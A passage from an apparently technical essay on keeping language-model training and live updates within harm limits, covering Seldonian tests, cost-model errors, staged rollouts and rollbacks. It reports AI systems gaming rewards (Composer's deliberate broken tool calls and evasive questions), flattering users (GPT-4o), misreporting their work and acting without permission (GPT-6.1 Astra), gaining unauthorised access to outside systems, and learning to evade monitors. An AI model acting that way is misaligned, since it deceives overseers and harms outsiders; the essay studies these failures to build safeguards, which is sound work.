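A learner that tries many policies and keeps the one that looks safest has a similar problem, since the winner may just have been lucky. The Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues described in 2019, separates the search from the test. Chittepu and colleagues name it as the basis of HC-RLHF. Its usual form works like this:

1. Divide the data into two parts before training.
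2. Train a candidate policy on the first part, and aim far enough below the limit that the candidate should pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's cost.
4. Accept the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise report that no solution was found and keep the old policy.

The procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy that breaks the limit. This holds however badly the second step goes, so it works for neural networks, whose training nobody can analyse exactly. Some good updates fail the test because there is too little data. An operator who retrains after a failure and tests on the same second part of the data loses the guarantee, because that part has now influenced the choice of policy.

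The bound covers only sampling error, not the other items on the earlier list. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* used a cost model that the researchers had trained themselves to judge the harm of test replies.

### How wrong cost models can be

Pandit and colleagues compared their own cost model with that of Safe RLHF on replies to 1,000 prompts, and had experts judge the replies that each model passed. For replies written by the Safe RLHF model, the results were:

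| Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed | Experts disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

Roughly 9% of the replies that each model accepted were harmful. But the Safe RLHF cost model also rejected at least 628 replies that the experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute these rejections to alarming words in the replies. One rejected reply contained only a warning that breaking into government databases was dangerous and unethical and should not be attempted. A policy trained against such a model has to avoid alarming words as well as harmful content.

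Their claim of 92% agreement with human judgement appears to come from the same counts. If so, the 92% is the share of passed replies that really were safe. The counts don't include how many of the rejected replies were harmful, so they don't give the detection rate that the correction formula requires.

Two automatic judges can also disagree about whether a safety method works. When Chittepu and colleagues increased the penalty on cost in their method for choosing among finished replies, the cost model's scores for 1,024 prompts improved, but ratings by GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. They attribute this to the GPT judge, which seems to give one overall grade, because its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but a method that exploited errors in the cost model would produce the same pattern,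 and human ratings could show which explanation is right.

A cost model can sort every case correctly and still get the average wrong. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a model trained on comparisons learns the order of costs but not their size, and that real costs often have a long tail because one accident leads to others. Suppose the limit is 3, nine episodes in ten cost 1, and the tenth costs 41, so the true average is 5. A learned model with its zero point at the limit might score the nine at −2 and the tenth at +6. It would order the episodes correctly and label each one correctly as safe or unsafe, but its average would be −1.2, which is within the limit.

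Their remedy is to train the model until unsafe episodes score above some positive number δ, not just above zero. They prove that this raises the scores of unsafe episodes throughout training. In the example, though, the tenth episode would need a score above 18 for the average to show a breach. That number can't be worked out from the labels, so the designer has to choose δ.

The learner can also underestimate future cost, which *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies as a key reason for breaches during training. The paper's method records risky regions and adds an artificial cost near them, which significantly reduced breaches at a similar reward.

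### Fresh labels, ensembles and pessimism

The most direct remedy is to label the new policy's replies and retrain the scoring model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this on reward models, where the same exploitation occurs. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges. A 410-million-parameter policy trained against reward models that were much smaller than the judge and had learned from its preferences. Each of four rounds collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions, and most settings had eight runs with different random seeds.

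The gap between the small models' scores and the large model's shrank from round to round. Keeping all the old labels along with the new ones worked far better than the alternatives. But the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever the settings. Starting each round from the original model was robust, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early exploitation. This is a problem for a system that learns while in use, since it normally continues from its current policy. A simulated judge is also more consistent than real people, so fresh human labels may help less than the simulated ones did.

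An ensemble is a set of several scoring models trained separately. Where they disagree, the score is uncertain, and a cautious learner can assume a higher cost. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining reward models are special or approximate cases of one formula. With the signs changed for a cost, it reads

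cautious cost = β × ln( average of exp(C/β) )

where the average is over the models. Suppose three models score a reply at 0, 0 and 3. A very large β gives their mean, 1, and a very small one gives the worst score, 3. With β = 1 the result is 2.0.

This works only if the models disagree. Three models trained on the same labels may all miss the same subtle harm and score it 0, and then there is no disagreement to signal a need for caution.

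The reported results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that gives uncertain rewards less weight. It cut reward hacking by 93.6%, but only in small grid worlds. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that train first on recorded data and then online. It reports that keeping the model closer to the original in the first stage increased reward hacking in the second, when the policy reached replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. Researchers generally assume that this constraint makes the second stage safer. Operators shouldn't check a system less in service because it was trained cautiously beforehand.

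### What a report of an experiment should show

Much of the evidence in this field consists of a table of final rewards and final costs. To judge whether a method kept its limit while learning, a reader needs more:

- the form of the limit, and what the cost function counts;
- the average cost of every policy used during the run, not only the last;
- the positive violation, alongside the reward earned in the same run;
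- the result of each random seed separately;
- the tail, such as the share of episodes above a stated cost and the average of the worst 1%;
- for a learned cost, its detection and false-alarm rates on the current policy's replies, with intervals, and a check by people or by a judge that training didn't use.

The number of random seeds matters because a method can break the limit in only some runs. If one run in five breaks it, three runs will all stay within the limit 51% of the time, and ten runs will do so 11% of the time. Averaging over seeds can also hide a failure, because runs well under the limit offset the one that exceeds it.

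A policy's expected cost has to be estimated. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates it with separate evaluation runs at each training episode, which is good practice in a simulator. A live service usually has only its users' episodes. The number of runs behind each estimate matters most for positive violation, because noise alone increases it. Suppose every policy costs exactly the permitted 2 cents and each estimate has a standard error of 0.14 cents. The overestimates count as breaches, and the underestimates don't offset them. The measured positive violation therefore grows by about 0.056 cents per estimate, or 56 cents over 1,000 estimates, even though no policy exceeded the limit.

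## Updating a text generator while it serves users

To improve a model from live use, an operator has to measure its harm while people are reading its replies. In small problems, a learner such as OptPess-LP can pick a new policy before every episode and still stay within the limit. With a language model, every update produces a policy with an unknown harm rate, and measuring that rate can take thousands of replies. It therefore makes sense to serve two frozen models, a baseline with a known record and a candidate that has learned from recent conversations. The candidate gets more traffic only as evidence about it builds up. The procedure as a whole is a proposal, though companies already use several of its parts.

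### Baseline, limits and filter

The baseline is an exact copy of the system in use, including its instructions and settings, kept unchanged until the release is over. The lower its harm rate, the more room the limit leaves for a candidate. In the example that follows, at most 0.2% of the baseline's replies are harmful and the limit is 0.5%. The 0.2% should be an upper bound from human-checked replies, because an average that was low by chance would make the room look bigger than it is. The operator keeps some traffic on the baseline throughout the release. Since the baseline is fixed, a change in its harm rate probably means that users are asking different things, and the operator can no longer rely on the 0.2%.

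Each type of harm needs its own limit, because otherwise a drop in insults could offset a rise in dangerous medical advice. The candidate can then serve no more traffic than the smallest share that any of these limits permits. Suppose the baseline gives dangerous medical advice in 0.05% of replies, the limit is 0.1%, and the candidate's rate could be as high as 1%. The mixing rule, which divides the slack by the candidate's worst possible excess over the baseline, permits at most 0.05 / 0.95 = 5.3% of traffic. If reviewers keep finding bad replies that fit none of the categories, the operator has left out a type of harm.

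Spending needs a limit on the average cost per reply and a hard budget for the total, including human checks and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring its training and test runs at roughly 20% of the computing that the monitored models use. At that rate, $1,000 buys about $833 of model use and $167 of monitoring. A growing gap between the supplier's bill and the costs the learner records suggests that the learner is missing some costs.

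The same filter checks the replies of both models before users see them. If only the candidate had a filter, nobody could tell its effect from the filter's. A rising share of blocked replies suggests that the model or the questions have got worse. A falling share is harder to interpret because the replies may be safer or the filter may be missing more harmful ones.

Alerts also lose their value if people stop believing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

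### A small share of the traffic

Suppose people have checked 60 of the candidate's replies to test prompts and found no harm. This supports an upper bound of about 5%, so the candidate may serve

(0.5 − 0.2) / (5 − 0.2) = 6.25%

of requests. Even if 5% of its replies really are harmful, the overall rate is 0.0625 × 5 + 0.9375 × 0.2 = 0.5%, exactly the limit.

The candidate gets a small share of requests first because test prompts differ from what users ask, even though 600 clean test replies would bring the bound down to 0.5% and permit a full release at once. The service has to pick these requests at random. If the candidate's users write in other languages or have longer conversations than everybody else, the random choice has failed and the harm rates aren't comparable.

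As with S-OPS, the people who get the trial policy bear its full risk, which here may be 5%, ten times the limit. An operator who finds this unacceptable has to either do more checking beforehand or ask for volunteers, whose questions may not be typical.

### Learning from what users do

The candidate learns from users' reactions, which are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two systems that learn this way.

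One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

on average, so the model does best by showing it only when *p* is above 25%. This is a fixed price on interrupting people. It works here because the designers know what threshold they want for each suggestion, and they don't need to hold an average or a total. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

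The other system, Composer, is an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases the new version. In comparisons on live traffic, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

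Composer also learned to cheat in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid negative reward by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second because the share of replies with edits was falling, and changed the reward. A learner under a cost limit can likewise gain from outcomes that aren't recorded, so the operator should count failed, blocked and abandoned replies, and watch for sudden changes in how often each kind occurs.

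Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results. That seems right for broken code, which users notice quickly, but it is less convincing for working code with a security flaw.

Composer's users give feedback within an hour of a suggested edit, but confirming harm may take days. If it takes ten days, a model that is updated every five hours will change 48 times before the evidence on any one version is complete. A training copy can keep updating at that pace, but the candidate that serves users has to stay frozen until the evidence on it is complete.

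The operator also needs a rule for missing feedback. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system in the style of Cursor's that records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds or keeps editing. This is a reasonable guess for suggestions, but an operator who also treated a missing harm report as a "no" would record every unreported harmful reply as harmless.

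Suppose the service gets 10,000 requests a day. The candidate then answers 625 a day, or 6,250 in ten days, and the results for the last of these are complete after another ten days. The service stays within the limit during the wait because the 6.25% share already allows for a harm rate of 5%. Raising the share before the results are complete could break the limit.

### Testing the update on something it was not trained for

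In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind its ChatGPT assistant, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though the model didn't learn continuously from live use.

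Several changes had each looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI initially believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the update generally did well in automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

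Adding a term to a combined reward reduces the relative weight of the existing terms. A separate limit on sycophancy would not have weakened in this way, but it would have required measuring sycophancy first. The user test relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had entered the reward, so a model that won approval through flattery would do well on both. A larger test would only have measured approval more precisely. Cursor's comparisons may share this weakness, since part of Composer's reward also comes from its edits.

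The update test should therefore use fresh replies, judged by people or by a model not used in training, and report each type of harm separately. The operator sets the sample size and the limits in advance. If every candidate passes, or experienced testers are uneasy about a model with excellent scores, the test is probably missing something. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the user test looks good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

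More recently, a test did stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without asking for permission. The procedure needs this kind of comparison between a candidate and its predecessor, made separately for each problem, though this decision concerned a whole new model and not a small update.

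### Widening the release

Suppose the results are complete and 25 of the candidate's 6,250 replies were harmful. That is 0.4%. A simple one-sided 95% upper bound is

0.4% + 1.645 × √(0.004 × 0.996 / 6,250) ≈ 0.53%

and the mixing rule now permits 0.3 / 0.33, or about 90% of traffic. The simple formula comes out a little low when harm is rare. An exact calculation gives 0.56% and a share of 84%.

At 90%, a candidate with a true rate of 0.4% would bring the overall rate to 0.38%, or 38 harmful replies a day compared with 20 from the baseline alone. This is within the limit, but the operator still has to decide whether the better replies are worth the additional harmful ones.

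A release also reduces the slack. If the candidate becomes the next baseline with a known rate of 0.4%, a later candidate with a 5% bound can start with only 0.1 / 4.6 = 2.2% of traffic, and collecting the same evidence takes almost three times as long. To keep learning at the same speed, an operator has to require that each new baseline is no more harmful than the old one.

The 95% confidence level applies to only one planned calculation. An operator who recalculates every day needs a confidence sequence. A cruder option is to plan ten checks and give each a tenth of the 5% error probability. With the same 25 harmful replies, the simple bound then rises to 0.61% and the permitted share falls to 74%.

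Suppose users start asking harder questions and both harm rates rise by half, to 0.3% for the baseline and 0.6% for the candidate. With the candidate at 90% of traffic, the overall rate is now 0.57%, which is over the limit. If the operator pools 6,250 new candidate replies with the old ones, the combined harm rate is only 0.5%, which underestimates the candidate's current rate. The operator can also detect the drift from the baseline's remaining traffic, but with 1,000 baseline replies a day, it takes about three weeks to reliably detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

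A low overall harm rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose 250 of the 6,250 replies went to people asking about their medication, and 20 of the 25 harmful replies were among them. The harm rate for this group is 8%, sixteen times the limit, while for everybody else it is 0.08%. The overall calculation still permits a 90% share for the candidate. A router could send the medication questions to the baseline and the rest to the candidate, but an operator who found the group by searching the results has to confirm the pattern on new replies, since some group will always look bad by chance. Proving that the candidate is safe for such a small group is slow. If the candidate has a 6.25% share, the group gets 25 candidate replies a day, so collecting even 600 harmless replies would take 24 days.

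If reviewers see only flagged replies and the cost model detects 40% of the harm, the 25 confirmed cases imply about 62 in total. The bound becomes about 1.3%, and the permitted share falls to 27%.

### Returning to the baseline automatically

The operator has to decide in advance what will end the release. One possible rule returns all traffic to the baseline as soon as a block of 1,000 replies from the candidate contains 13 harmful ones. If the candidate's true rate of harmful replies is 0.53%, about one block in 300 triggers the rule by chance. At 9,000 candidate replies a day, this causes a false alarm about once a month. If the rate jumps to 2%, the 13th harmful reply comes after about 650 replies, or less than two hours.

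That calculation assumes somebody recognises harm immediately. If confirmation takes ten days, the candidate gives 90,000 replies in the meantime, 1,800 of them harmful. The decision to return to the previous model therefore needs a faster signal, such as complaints, blocked replies or scores from a cost model, even if it is less accurate. A false alarm only lowers quality somewhat until people have looked into it. Widening the release can wait for slower, more reliable results.

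OpenAI released its GPT-4o update on a Thursday and Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. An operator can switch back faster if the old model is still serving part of the traffic, but it needs enough spare computers to handle all the requests.

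If the new questions raise the baseline's harm rate above 0.5%, going back to it won't keep the system within the limit, and neither will mixing it with the candidate, unless the candidate is safer. Otherwise, the operator needs a more restrictive fallback, such as a stricter filter, refusing to answer, or passing the question to a human.

After rolling back a model, the operator also has to fix the cause of the problem, or the next candidate will learn the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, then changed the training tasks before continuing. Repeated rollbacks of new candidates are a sign that the operator hasn't fixed the reward.

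### Counting the costs of training

Harm during training matters much more once a text generator can use tools, because a training or test run can then affect people who have nothing to do with the service.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies then paused part of their training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

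OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expects to need more pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then or soon after, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

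Measuring the harm rate per reply to users would have missed all of this. A limit has to cover training and testing, and it has to include harm to outsiders. Limiting the average rate also works poorly here. If one training episode in a million affects an outside system, ten million episodes produce about ten incidents. It would take three million episodes without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. An adaptive penalty on harm can't prevent the first incident either, because it rises only after one has happened.

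Containment works like a shield. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, even though they lose whatever they could learn from it. Because containment can fail, the company also monitors what its agents do. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

If monitoring results enter the reward, a policy can learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the monitor for its training runs to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing the record of an agent's actions where nobody can alter it, and pausing a run automatically before it does harm.

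OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

### Existing practice and the guarantees that remain

The companies' accounts support parts of the procedure but not the procedure as a whole. Neither Jain nor Jackson and colleagues mention a separate limit on harm or an automatic return to an earlier model.

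| Part | What companies say they do | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from users | Frequent updates from live reactions (Cursor) | Freezing a candidate until its harm results are complete |
| Share of traffic | Tests on a small group of users (OpenAI) | Calculating the share from the slack and an upper bound on harm |
| Update test | Evaluations, expert testing and user comparisons | A high-confidence bound for each type of harm |
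| Return | People decide to go back to an earlier version (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Automatic return when a harm count crosses a threshold |
| Training | Containment, monitoring and pauses | A complete safety case before a run continues |

Many of the guarantees from earlier sections fail for a language model. The guarantees for OptPess-LP and S-OPS depend on visit counts, and CPO's bound is usually too loose for replies of thousands of tokens. The convergence proofs for price-based training assume an ideal learner. SOOPER needs reliable estimates of uncertainty, and a shield needs an exact definition of harm.

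The mixing rule and the update test still apply to text generators because they use only each model's measured harm rate, not its internal workings. Hard caps on tokens and money also still apply. The harm rates are reliable only if the models stay frozen, the service assigns requests at random, the labels are right, and users' questions haven't changed. The operator can ensure the first two conditions but can only check the other two repeatedly. Even when all four hold, the guarantee covers only the candidates that users see, and training may never produce one that is both better than the baseline and safe enough to replace it.
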